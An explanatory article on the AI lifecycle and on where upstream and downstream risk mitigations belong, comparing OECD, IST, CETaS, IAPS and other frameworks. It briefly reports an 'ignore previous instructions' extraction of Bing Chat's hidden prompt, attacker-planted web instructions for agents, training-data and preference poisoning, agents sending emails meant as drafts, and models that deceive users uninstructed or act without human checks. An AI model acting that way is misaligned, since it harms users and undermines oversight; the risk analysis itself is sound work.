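# The AI lifecycle as a guide to where risk mitigations belong, and the difference between upstream and downstream

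## What are the stages in the life of an AI system?

The AI lifecycle is the sequence of stages an artificial intelligence (AI) system passes through, from planning and data collection to everyday use, monitoring and retirement. Engineers drew up such sequences to organise their own work, but governments, companies and researchers now also use them to manage risk, because different people can prevent harm in different ways at each stage. A developer can remove dangerous documents from the training data months before a model exists, and a company that runs a chatbot can block an abusive user within minutes. Both are mitigations, meaning technical or policy measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. Work done before a model is released to the public is called "upstream", and what happens to the model afterwards is called "downstream".

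### From plan to everyday use

Most of this debate concerns general-purpose models, often called foundation models. A company trains such a model for many tasks, and others build products on it. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is old, but enough is public about how it was made to show the usual order of events.

The developer first plans what the model should be able to do, how much data and computing power it needs, and what architecture it will have (the layout of the neural network that turns an input into an output). *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) recommends that developers also make a first assessment of the model's likely impact at this stage and, if they can, write down the safety requirements that later decisions to go ahead will depend on.

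The next stage is data collection, in which developers gather enormous amounts of text from the internet, add licensed material, and clean and filter the result. For GPT-4, OpenAI used automatic classifiers and a list of words to find and remove documents that probably contained inappropriate erotic text.

The next stage is pretraining, a long and expensive computation. A program feeds the network one passage of text after another, compares the network's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and slightly adjusts the network's weights to make later predictions more accurate. Weights are the numbers that determine the network's output for a given input. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) repeats an estimate that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, which comes from a blog post and not from OpenAI. Anyone who has the weights can run the model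 and change it. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but is not yet a dependable assistant.

Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples, some of which pair an instruction with a good response. To reduce harmful behaviour, OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank several answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model to predict such rankings. Further training adjusts the main model's weights to make it more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Anthropic, a rival developer, has used feedback from an AI system in place of human rankings. Developers call this work of making a model behave as they intend "alignment".

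Before and during testing, the developer measures the model's performance on data outside the training set. Testers also deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour under safe conditions, which is called red teaming. If the results are bad, the developer goes back to fine-tuning or should delay the next step.

Release is when people outside the developer get access to the model. Janjeva and colleagues distinguish several routes. A developer can build the model into its own application. It can offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Or it can publish the model, including its weights, for anyone to download. Ee and colleagues advise developers to release models in stages, with trusted testers and limited pilots before the general public.

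An application is software that uses the model for a particular purpose. Its makers write instructions for the model, connect it to data and design what the user sees. Microsoft's developers, for instance, gave the chatbot Bing Chat hidden instructions. Outside researchers extracted them by telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and write out the start of the document. A deployer is an organisation that uses the finished system in its own operations, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant.

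During use, developers and deployers watch for errors and abuse, and can respond by limiting some users, removing a feature or shutting the model down. Problems that appear during use often originate in earlier stages. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator opened an investigation into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application, partly on the ground that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data in training. Janjeva and colleagues recount that ChatGPT resumed service in Italy within four weeks, after OpenAI changed how it presented its privacy policy to users. OpenAI thus responded at the stage of use to a complaint that went back to data collection.

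### Four stage maps compared

No list of stages has become standard. The closest is in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD wanted to give governments a common vocabulary. Its original version had four phases, the first of which, "design, data and models", combined planning, data work and model building. By 2024 the OECD's own analysts and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had long been using a list that separated these activities. The OECD (2024) judged this list to be the same in substance but clearer. NIST's version has six stages. The OECD definition in force since May 2024 has seven, because it adds retirement, and it also mentions adapting existing models. The OECD's *Advancing accountability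 in AI* uses the lifecycle to sort tools for assessing and treating risk by the stage at which an organisation would use them. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system and its lifecycle.

*A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, had a narrower purpose. It set out seven stages to show policymakers where they could act against malicious use of foundation models, such as fraud and disinformation. Kangeter assumes that a mitigation works only if it fits one particular step. Malicious use mostly happens after release, which may be why he divides that period so finely.

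Janjeva and colleagues wrote for the UK government in the months before its 2023 Global AI Safety Summit, on behalf of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They grouped risks under only three headings. The unusual one is "longer-term deployment and diffusion", which covers harms that arise even when no system fails and nobody misuses one, because widespread AI changes incentives and the balance of power. Their examples include lost jobs, concentrated wealth and arms races between states.

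Ee and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), designed their lifecycle for developers of the most capable models. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies use lifecycle maps to check that each phase of work has its own safety tasks and are advised to do those tasks early. They started from the OECD and NIST stages and OpenAI's 2022 account of its own process. OpenAI had a separate stage for alignment, but Ee and colleagues combined it with pretraining in one phase because alignment methods were still changing.

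The table shows in which stage of each map a given piece of work falls.

| Piece of work | OECD (seven stages) | Kangeter, for IST (seven) | Janjeva and colleagues, for CETaS (three) | Ee and colleagues, for IAPS (six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan and design | none | Design, training and testing | Plan scope and design architecture |
| Collecting data | Collect and process data | Data collection and preprocessing | Design, training and testing | Collect and process data |
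| Choosing the architecture | Build or adapt models | Model architecture | Design, training and testing | Plan scope and design architecture |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Build or adapt models | Model training and evaluation | Design, training and testing | Train and align model |
| Testing | Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Model training and evaluation | Design, training and testing | Evaluate, iterate, and mitigate |
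| Release | Make available for use/deploy | Model deployment | Deployment and usage | Staged deployment |
| Building applications | Build or adapt models | Model application; user interaction | Deployment and usage | none |
| Use and monitoring | Operate and monitor | Ongoing monitoring and maintenance | Deployment and usage | Operate and monitor |
| Retirement | Retire/decommission | none | none | none |
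| Spread through society | none | none | Longer-term deployment and diffusion | a task within "Operate and monitor" |

Some of the gaps follow from each lifecycle's purpose. Ee and colleagues describe a developer's own work, so they include no stage for companies that build applications, and they concede that this can lead a developer to treat what others do with its model as "out of frame". Kangeter combines training and evaluation, which is harder to justify in a map for policymakers because it is natural to make a release depend on test results. None of the four has a stage for a developer's internal use of its own model, before or without release.

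A risk may also be listed under a different stage from the one where it originates. Janjeva and colleagues sort risks by the stage at which they may occur. They put bias under long-term diffusion, where its social effects build up, although they trace much of it to the datasets developers use for training.

The number of stages depends, then, on what someone wants the map to show. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) count 32 in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*. They start a new stage wherever there is a change in who has access, what materials those people can reach, or how they reach them. They therefore separate instruction fine-tuning from alignment, which most maps merge. To corrupt instruction fine-tuning, an attacker has to plant bad pairs of instruction and response, which the people who curate the data have the access to do. To corrupt alignment,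 the attacker has to falsify the preference rankings, which the people who do the ranking have the access to do. The two stages therefore need different defences.

Mitigations can also be organized by function or by threat instead of by stage. Organizing by function, as in NIST's "govern, map, measure, manage" scheme, leaves room for measures that apply throughout the lifecycle, such as protection against disloyal staff. Organizing by threat starts from attackers' known methods, so it is of little use against harms that have no attacker, such as mass unemployment. Ee and colleagues recommend using both alongside the lifecycle.

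### Branches and loops

A list of stages looks like a straight line, and the life of a general-purpose model is not one.

The lifecycle branches. Suppose a hospital group buys access to a model and builds an assistant on it for summarising patients' letters. The group makes a plan, collects letters, adapts the model, tests the assistant, gives it to doctors, monitors it and eventually switches it off. That is a complete lifecycle, and it began after the model's own release. Thousands of other organisations may be doing the same with the same model, each at its own pace, so the model can be in planning, testing and retirement at once in different applications.

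Applications that reach a model through an API remain tied to it, so they change when the model is updated. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage because they spread automatically, often with no manual review, so a hospital may test one version and run another. Downstream developers can also change what a system does. Soon after GPT-4's launch, independent developers were using it to build agents that pursue goals over many steps. OpenAI had warned in its documentation that further fine-tuning, or prompts that make a model write out its reasoning, could produce jumps in what the same base model can do. A test before release therefore measures the model only as it is at that time.

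The OECD notes that the phases in its lifecycle often repeat and need not come in order. A short loop runs between testing and fine-tuning, and a longer one runs from use back to data collection, where conversations and ratings from users become training material for the next version. Janjeva and colleagues describe the commercial side of this longer loop as a snowball, in which the best models attract the most users, whose data improve the models further. Batzolis and colleagues warn that malicious users can give corrupt feedback that persists into later versions. They also warn of "model collapse", the decline in quality when developers repeatedly train models on text that models wrote.

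Software engineers changed their picture of development in a similar way. Microsoft's well-known process for secure development ran in one direction, from requirements to release. DevSecOps, a later approach, joins development to operations and is often drawn as a figure eight on its side.

The same measure can come late in one model's life and early in the next one's. For example, a company might screen users' conversations with its current model for abuse. If that screening also decides which conversations go into the next training set, it is one of the earliest measures in the next model's life.

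### When the system acts by itself

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) revises the lifecycle for AI systems that operate a computer on someone's behalf by clicking, typing, running commands and calling other programs. A mistake that a chatbot would usually make only in text can lead one of these agents to delete a file, leak a secret or make an unwanted transfer.

Chen and colleagues divide the lifecycle into Creation, Deployment, Operation and Maintenance. Creation covers planning, data, training and testing. That puts one stage before release and three from release onwards, compared with four and two for Ee and colleagues.

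Deployment matters more for agents because someone has to connect the model to tools, logged-in accounts, permissions and perhaps a lasting memory. Each connection changes the risk, even though the model's weights stay the same. For example, one agent may only be able to read a mailbox while another can also send from it, and no test of the underlying model would reveal this difference. Batzolis and colleagues likewise count control over agents' permissions among the activities that older lifecycle maps leave implicit.

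During operation, the agent sees only part of the computer's state, windows change between steps, and a web page may contain instructions that an attacker planted. Chen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that keeps working productively after losing track of a condition set at the start of the task, such as "draft, do not send". Maintenance deals with changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a redesigned interface or a new extension, which can mean that earlier tests no longer give assurance.

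Chen and colleagues assembled this map from existing studies, ran no experiments with it, and warn that real incidents will not fall neatly into its stages. Its most useful part is the rule that a problem belongs mainly to the earliest stage at which it materially entered or at which someone could still have constrained it. Janjeva and colleagues instead file a risk by the stage at which harm may occur. For example, if an agent sends an email that its user wanted only as a draft, the failure becomes visible during Operation. It may have originated in Creation, if training rewarded finishing tasks more than following the conditions attached to them, or in Deployment, if the operator granted a permission to send that the work never required.

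## What do "upstream" and "downstream" mean for a risk and for a mitigation?

The simplest map of the AI lifecycle has two stages, upstream and downstream, separated by release. Writers on AI policy apply both words to risks and to mitigations, and Kangeter distinguishes the two uses. His definitions come from a working group that met in January 2024 to continue the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* (2023). That study sorted the risks of foundation models into six categories and examined how each one changes as outsiders get more access to a model. The group agreed to also consider where in the lifecycle a risk arises and where someone can act against it.

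- An upstream risk is inherent to the model itself and results from its training and development. IST's examples are a "race to the bottom", in which companies hurry products to market and neglect safety, and "capability overhang", in which a model turns out to have abilities that its developers did not foresee.
- A downstream risk results from users' interactions with a model. The examples are malicious use and "taking the human out of the loop", in which, for instance, a model acts on its own decisions with no person checking them.
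- An upstream mitigation targets the model's development and its training before deployment.
- A downstream mitigation targets release, fine-tuning by third parties, the building of applications, or users' interactions with the system.

Members of the group adopted this scheme because they thought it would help them explain to policymakers what an intervention does and what it might achieve. They also expected its technical starting point to leave less room for emotion and personal bias. One member warned that the terms need careful handling, because a risk and the measure against it can each be upstream or downstream. The others agreed, but thought the finer sorting would lead to better-targeted measures. Kangeter concedes that the division is a simplification, like the division of models into "open" and "closed".

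### Four combinations

The member's warning turns two labels into four combinations.

| | Upstream mitigation | Downstream mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream risk:** a model has a dangerous ability that its developer did not foresee | Testers search for unexpected abilities before release, and the developer retrains the model | Someone discovers the ability after release, and the developer withdraws access |
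| **Downstream risk:** a criminal uses a model for fraud | Testers play the part of the fraudster before release, and the developer trains the model to refuse the requests that worked | The developer detects the fraud and closes the account, and prosecutors charge the criminal |

A developer can act against an upstream risk late in the lifecycle if it keeps the model on its own servers. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the developer can then revoke access when an unforeseen danger appears. OpenAI's response to the Italian regulator's complaint about training data was also a late mitigation of an upstream risk.

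### Malicious use, stage by stage

Kangeter worked out measures at each stage for only one of IST's six categories, malicious use. He includes in it fraud and other crime, campaigns that undermine elections and social cohesion, human rights abuses by authoritarian states, attacks on critical infrastructure, and conflict between states. The working group recommended these measures:

| Stage | Measures against malicious use | Side |
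|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | Disclose where datasets come from; remove suspicious data; protect sensitive data with privacy techniques | Upstream |
| Model architecture | Hold roundtables for verified researchers; set security standards against theft of models; fund joint work on secure development; protect and reward whistleblowers; use privacy techniques | Upstream |
| Training and evaluation | Audit the security of training environments; protect and reward whistleblowers; pay outsiders who find flaws; conduct red teaming | Upstream |
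| Deployment | Protect and reward whistleblowers; monitor automatically for misuse; build in anomaly detection with alerts | Downstream |
| Application | Require human oversight in high-risk uses; restrict what kinds of application people may build; conduct red teaming | Downstream |
| User interaction | Prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes, under existing law | Downstream |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Set up channels for reporting abuse; publicise them; protect people who report; review the channels regularly; monitor automatically for misuse | Downstream |

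There are 12 entries before release and 12 after, although the risk is downstream. One of Kangeter's fraud cases shows how entries from both sides could work together. A finance worker at a multinational company paid $25 million after a video call in which criminals used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, to pose as the company's chief financial officer. The risk was downstream because it came from the criminals' decision. Before release, a developer could have asked testers to impersonate an executive with its model and then fixed whatever let them succeed. After release, automated monitoring might have detected the attempt, and a reporting channel could have helped warn other companies.

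Downstream measures catch some abuse. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that groups based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write social media comments, invent people for fake accounts, and debug code. Kangeter credits the company with stopping them. OpenAI said the groups had struggled to attract genuine engagement, so it is hard to know how much harm stopping them prevented.

Kangeter offers no comparable case for the upstream measures, and the whole list rests on the working group's judgement rather than on tests. Some entries are also far from the harm. Roundtables where researchers share secure practices may make models harder to steal, but they do not hinder a paying customer who wants help with a phishing email. Whistleblower protection appears under three stages because it concerns a company's people rather than a particular step in their work. The 24 entries describe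 only 19 different measures, which fits poorly with Kangeter's own principle that an effective mitigation must be tailored to one step.

### Three questions behind one word

"Upstream" can describe where the cause of a harm enters, where a measure acts, or which company takes the measure. These often differ, but they can coincide, as when a developer finds that its training data are biased and corrects them before training.

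OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. It published a version with 124 million weights in February 2019 and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November, which gave researchers time in between to study the risks. Much of the concern was about what other people might do with the model, which is a downstream risk. Delaying the larger versions was a downstream mitigation because it targeted release, even though OpenAI was the upstream developer. Likewise, the developer of a general-purpose model applies a downstream mitigation when it forbids certain kinds of application.

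Third-party fine-tuning reverses the pattern because it is training that happens downstream. IST's definitions do not fully cover it. Kangeter lists it among the targets of downstream mitigations but defines downstream risks only by users' interactions. A company that retrains someone else's model is not interacting with it as a user does, and the original developer did not do the retraining. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), companies that modify models can create or amplify risks by improving a model's capabilities or weakening its safety features, which can make rules for upstream developers ineffective. A usable definition of downstream risk therefore has to cover how people build on a model as well as how they use it.

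Customers, at the far downstream end, can also change what happens upstream. *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2*, a later IST report (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025), gives an example from cloud computing. A US executive order led government buyers to require suppliers to turn on activity logging by default, which then became standard for all cloud services. A government could ask AI developers for safety tests in the same way.

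Even the place where a measure acts can be ambiguous, since a developer may build a safeguard at one stage that takes effect at another. For example, Kangeter lists anomaly detection, which flags unusual activity, under deployment, although he describes it as something to incorporate into the model's architecture. Nine months later, Tkeshelashvili and Saade listed it under architecture, which moved it from downstream to upstream even though it still worked the same way.

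### Cases the definitions do not settle

Kangeter treats the race to the bottom as a risk inherent to the model. In 2023, however, the Institute for Security and Technology had attributed it to competition. AI companies expect the market to settle around a few leading models, so each hurries to be among them and may cut corners on safety, security and ethics. A model's weights don't cause this, so retraining the model would not end it. Some of the harm occurs upstream, when a company shortens its testing, and some at the border between upstream and downstream, when a company releases a model too soon.

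Taking the human out of the loop is a more mixed category, with causes in training, modification and use. IST's 2023 definition covers models that act without human verification, strategically deceive users without instructions to do so, or improve or copy themselves. Kangeter puts all of this under downstream risks. But if nobody told a model to deceive, the user's request does not explain the deception, and training is the likelier source. By contrast, whoever sets up the system decides whether a person must approve its actions. IST also mentions Gorilla, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that could call other software with no person involved because third-party researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had fine-tuned it to do so.

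Capability overhang also spans upstream and downstream, since IST includes abilities that emerge only when someone later fine-tunes the model. Kangeter does not classify the two remaining categories as upstream or downstream. Reinforcing bias seems upstream, because IST traces it to biased data and flawed design. Compliance failure could be either, because it covers both developers and users who ignore safeguards or rules.

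The argument that a deceptive model harms nobody until somebody uses it supports Kangeter, but it would make every risk from a released model downstream. One could equally argue that nobody can misuse a model that was never trained, which would make every risk upstream. Chen and colleagues' rule, which traces a problem back to the earliest stage at which someone could have constrained it, would also place most misuse upstream, since the developer could nearly always have done something earlier.

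Most harms require both a model and a user, so sorting them requires identifying what made the difference compared with the normal case. If the harm would disappear when an ordinary, honest user worked with the same model, as fraud would, its cause lies in the use. If it would remain, as uninstructed deception would, its cause lies in the model, and a comparison with the original version would show whether a later modification introduced it. The race to the bottom would remain in both comparisons because its cause lies outside the lifecycle, so it needs its own heading.

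Such a rule would have to apply to particular harms instead of whole categories, and allow for a harm having two causes at once. Its weak point is the idea of an "ordinary user", because a developer that knows thousands of customers will try to get around the safeguards can hardly treat their behaviour as exceptional.

This problem also affects the legal reason that members of IST's working group gave for the distinction. They expected disputes, under existing liability law, over which harms a developer could have foreseen when it released an open model. They suggested that focusing on upstream risks might help identify foreseeable harms and so clarify the developer's duty of care, its legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. But a risk can be upstream without being foreseeable. Capability overhang, IST's own example of an upstream risk, consists of abilities that developers did not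 foresee, while any developer can predict fraud, which is downstream. A court would still have to ask what the developer knew or should have known, whether the cause arose before or after release.

### Two policy mistakes

Lawmakers who assume that a measure must act where the risk arises may regulate only the uses of AI whenever a harm arises in use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this can lower safety. In the simplest version of their model, a general-purpose developer first brings the technology to a safety level β₀. A specialist company then raises it to β₁ for its own application. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level, and each pays for the safety it adds:

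Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine the costs. The squares mean that each improvement costs more than the last.

For example, let r be 4, let both cost factors be 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer does best by delivering a safety level of 1, the specialist raises it to 2, and each earns a profit of 3. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach at least 1.6. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this minimum, so it invests nothing and earns 3.2. The specialist reaches 1.6 by itself and earns only 0.64. The rule reduces final safety from 2 to 1.6.

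If the regulator instead requires 1.2 from the developer and 2.3 from the specialist, final safety rises to 2.3. The developer earns 3.16 and the specialist 3.39, both more than they would earn with no rule. Neither company would have invested this much alone, but under the rule each can count on the other to do its part.

Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings. In one of their examples, with three specialists, a rule for specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three applications. These results are theoretical and use no data from real companies. The model treats safety as a single quantity that companies can buy and that brings in revenue, and it leaves out criminals, so it applies better to a poorly made medical application than to fraud.

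It also doesn't count against downstream rules in general, since the harm in the model comes from a weak rule that stands alone. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a 2023 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that some interventions work better at choke points downstream of the foundation model. For example, an app store could remove fraudulent applications.

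Confusing where a risk arises with who should act on it can also lead lawmakers to give a company a duty it cannot perform. Suppose a model's training data make its medical summaries less accurate for some groups of patients, and a law requires every hospital using the model to correct the cause. A hospital with ordinary API access receives the model's outputs but has no access to the training data. It can compare the summaries with the original letters and stop using the model, so a duty to test and monitor would be reasonable. The opposite error would be to require a developer that has published a model's weights to monitor every later use of the model, because people can run it on computers the developer cannot see.

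Lawmakers can respond to the same downstream risk by placing duties on different companies. For risks from modifying a model, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* includes two options. A law could require downstream developers, or only those most likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Or it could require upstream developers to reduce the risk, for instance by limiting what modifications others can make. Knowing that the risk is downstream is not enough to choose between these options. Lawmakers also need to know who has the access and information to act, and how many companies they would have to supervise.

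### What IST did with the terms in 2025

IST's March 2025 report, by Tkeshelashvili and Saade, no longer uses the words "upstream" and "downstream". It keeps Kangeter's seven stages and presents 39 measures, 22 technical and 17 concerning policy, but it labels the stages by who should act. Data collection, architecture, and training and evaluation are "for builders", meaning the organisations that develop models. Deployment, application, user interaction and monitoring are "for builders and users", and users here include companies that put AI into their services or internal operations.

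Release still separates the two groups of stages, with 19 measures before it and 20 after. But the labels now indicate only which organisation acts. Tkeshelashvili and Saade classify failures by type, not by where the cause enters. Executives may fail to support compliance, internal procedures may not match an organisation's policies, or employees and automated systems may not perform as intended. Tkeshelashvili and Saade also deal better with measures that belong to no single stage. For example, they list a security programme once, under architecture, and note that it applies to every later stage.

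They do not explain why the terms changed. Their subject was compliance failures, not malicious use, so the change does not necessarily mean that IST had rejected the older terms. The new labels are also hard to apply to third-party fine-tuning. A company that retrains another company's model both develops a model and uses someone else's technology, so it could count as either a builder or a user.

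## Should a risk be treated where it first arises?

A common view is that a risk should be treated at its source. Janjeva and colleagues told British policymakers that interventions would work best "at the point in the lifecycle where risk first arises". A developer who followed this advice would deal with a dangerous ability during training and leave as little as possible to filters, monitoring and the police. Environmental planners and software engineers have similar rules. Records of software projects and the history of road safety can be used to test parts of the idea, although neither concerns AI.

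### The reasons for acting early

Janjeva and colleagues give several reasons to treat a risk where it first arises. A measure aimed at the source of one risk can be narrow, so it should hinder useful innovation less. General-purpose models also spread into so many sectors that nobody may be able to foresee every harm, and a change to the model itself helps in all of them. Problems that a developer neglects can add to one another later. For example, a model that can deceive people is more useful to criminals. Janjeva and colleagues also quote Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the size and complexity of AI models make it much harder to add security afterwards.

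A case cited by Janjeva and colleagues shows the appeal of treating a risk where it first arises. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had been fine-tuned to be helpful, harmless and truthful, yet it gave detailed advice on committing a robbery when a user asked. Researchers suspected that the fine-tuning examples had included too few harmful requests, so the model had learned to give information even when it was harmful. A filter for questions about robbery might have left the model just as willing to help with burglary, while better training examples might have dealt with both. The explanation was only a hypothesis, though, and Janjeva and colleagues support their general claim with reasons and single cases rather than by comparing early and late measures.

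They illustrate how to set priorities with a mitigation hierarchy they adapted from environmental impact assessment, in which planners study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Assessors usually prefer to avoid damage, then to reduce it, then to repair it, and only as a last resort to compensate for it elsewhere. For a planned road through a wetland, the four options would be to move the route, narrow the road, replant the verges afterwards, or create a new wetland somewhere else.

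This hierarchy ranks responses by what happens to the damage, regardless of the stage at which someone acts. A developer can avoid any misuse by the public even at a late stage, by finding a dangerous ability in final testing and never releasing the model. Removing most dangerous documents from the training data happens earlier but only reduces the harm. Early measures do have an advantage in road planning, because changing a route on a map costs much less than moving a finished road. But one planning authority can usually decide the whole route, and no one has that much control over a general-purpose model once thousands of companies build on it.

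It can also be unclear where a risk first arises, which is the problem that made misuse hard to call upstream or downstream. The source of a fraud could be the criminal's decision or the developer's earlier failure to prevent it. Janjeva and colleagues do not apply the rule strictly. They call for measures at every stage, and their proposals for improving visibility and promoting good practice include six for development, four for deployment and six for the long-term spread of AI.

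Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the organisation SaferAI, make a more precise case for early work. They start from the pressure of time. Once a company has finished training a model, any further analysis delays a product. The company should therefore do in advance everything that does not need the finished model:

1. It models the risks by writing out, step by step, how an ability could lead to harm.
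2. It sets a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
3. It turns the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. One threshold concerns the model, such as its score on hacking tasks. Its partner concerns the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they must stop once the model reaches that score.
4. It estimates which safeguards the model will need by using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the computing power and data that go into it.

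After training, the company still has to measure the model against the thresholds and do open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody listed in advance.

The idea of a risk tolerance comes from older industries. In aviation, the US regulator, rather than the manufacturers, set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Campos and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set a comparable limit when they wrote.

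The argument for planning early leaves open where the planned measures should act. A threshold set a year before training may require a filter that works only when customers are using the service. The framework also includes a reason not to trust early plans completely. Developers once assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only through knowledge it had acquired in training. Then models became able to read very long inputs, so a user could supply the knowledge during a conversation. A company that had planned only for knowledge from training would have to revise its risk model.

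### Do late repairs cost more?

Software engineers call their version of the rule "shift left". It means moving tests and security checks earlier, into design and coding, which are further left on a project plan that runs from left to right. The usual justification is that a mistake should cost far more to correct when found late, because one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, dozens of wrong tests and many pages of wrong documentation.

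In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to software engineer Barry Boehm's 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, or to his related work. Boehm's data came from large 1970s systems at companies such as IBM, and his chart showed costs rising about 100-fold before delivery. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources with evidence from real projects, and they could not obtain the data behind the older work. A report on NASA projects had listed nine "studies" in support of the effect, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and four of the entries were fictitious examples.

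Engineers nevertheless believed it. Menzies and colleagues asked professional developers about 11 supposed laws of software engineering. The developers agreed most strongly that mistakes in requirements are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in production, though only 16 people rated that statement.

To test the belief, Menzies and colleagues used records from 171 commercial projects between 2006 and 2014, after excluding 41 with fewer than 30 recorded defects. Developers logged their working time in minutes and noted the phase in which each defect entered the software and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided the time a team spent on a check by the number of defects it found there. That time included meetings and running tests, so the measure could overstate the time needed per defect in slow, late tests, which if anything made it easier to find that delay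 increased the time needed.

The table gives the median minutes per defect, for the earliest and latest checks with enough data.

| Phase in which the defect entered | Minutes to fix at the earliest check | Minutes to fix at the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 (design inspection) | 11 (system test) |
| Planning | 8 (requirements review) | 24 (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 (requirements review) | 24 (system test) |
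| Design | 11 (design review) | 14 (acceptance test) |
| Coding | 10 (code review) | 16 (acceptance test) |

The late fix took longer in every row, but only 1.1 to 3 times as long, far less than 100 times. The only statistically reliable difference was the threefold rise for planning mistakes. The slowest tenth of repairs showed no hundredfold rise either. For requirements mistakes, these repairs took at least 42 minutes in the first review and at least 126 in the system test.

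These figures are evidence against a very large penalty for delay, but they don't rule out a modest one. Menzies and colleagues counted a late phase as much more expensive only if it cost more than all the earlier phases together, which is a demanding standard. Fix times also varied so much within each phase that a moderate rise could be hard to detect. The size of the penalty matters to a manager deciding how much to spend on early checks. If a late repair costs 100 times as much as an early one, almost any extra check pays for itself, but if it costs 1.6 times as much, only a cheap check does.

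Boehm's large penalty for late fixes may also hold in cases the study did not cover. The study's projects were small, with a median team of six people, and three quarters of them finished within four months. Boehm's data had shown the cost of fixing defects rising less steeply in small projects. At a workshop, participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that defects in large projects cost 117 and 137 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, although they supplied no raw data. All 171 projects in the study used a development method with frequent reviews, created and promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. The records also stop at delivery, so they do not cover the stage where the choice between upstream and downstream measures for AI begins.

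The cost of fixing an AI system late depends on the fix. A developer can change a filter on its own servers much as it changes other modern software, so the small penalty for late fixes that Menzies and colleagues found is a reasonable guide. The most direct way to remove a subject from a finished model's knowledge is to take the documents about it out of the training data and repeat pretraining, which is among the most expensive steps in the lifecycle. In this case, the older view that one early mistake spoils everything after it is closer to the truth. Shift left therefore makes more sense for decisions about training data than for decisions about filters.

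Repair time is also only part of the problem. A defect in an unfinished program harms nobody, so developers need only compare how long it would take to fix at different stages. If a released model helps criminals for six months before anyone notices, that harm counts too, even if the repair takes an afternoon. This favours finding problems before release, but a test just before release and a measure during data collection can do that equally well.

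### What injury prevention adds

Road safety researchers also had to choose between acting on the first cause and acting later. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, divided an injury into three phases. In the pre-crash phase, something raises the chance of a collision. In the crash phase, energy reaches the people in the car. In the post-crash phase, rescuers and doctors limit the damage.

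Baker and Haddon considered alcohol probably the most important human factor in the pre-crash phase of serious collisions. Between half and three quarters of the drivers who had apparently caused the crashes that killed them had been drinking. Baker and Haddon nevertheless rejected the idea that most of the effort should therefore go into drunk driving. They wrote that the choice of countermeasures "should not be determined by the relative importance of contributing factors", and that priority should go to whatever reduces injuries most. Airbags and guardrails save lives whether the driver is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, and also when a tyre bursts or the road is icy.

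Their sentence is about how important a cause is, but their examples also apply to timing. An airbag works just before injury, after all those causes have acted, and it can protect people from more of them than any single measure aimed at drivers could.

The idea grew out of work by Hugh De Haven, whose 1942 study looked at people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. According to Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, most earlier researchers had looked for the failings of whoever started an accident. De Haven studied the injury itself and how much force a body can bear. His work showed that a substantial majority of people who died in car crashes would have lived if designers had built the cars to protect them. The most useful discovery was therefore about the injury, at the end of the chain of events.

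Haddon turned this into ten strategies, which *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists from eliminating the hazard to rehabilitating the injured person. Most of them have a rough counterpart in AI. A developer could decide not to train a model with a given ability (eliminating the hazard), keep a finished model off the market (preventing the hazard's release), admit only verified customers (separating people from the hazard) or filter requests (putting up a barrier). Software companies could repair the weaknesses that hackers exploit (making people more resistant to injury).

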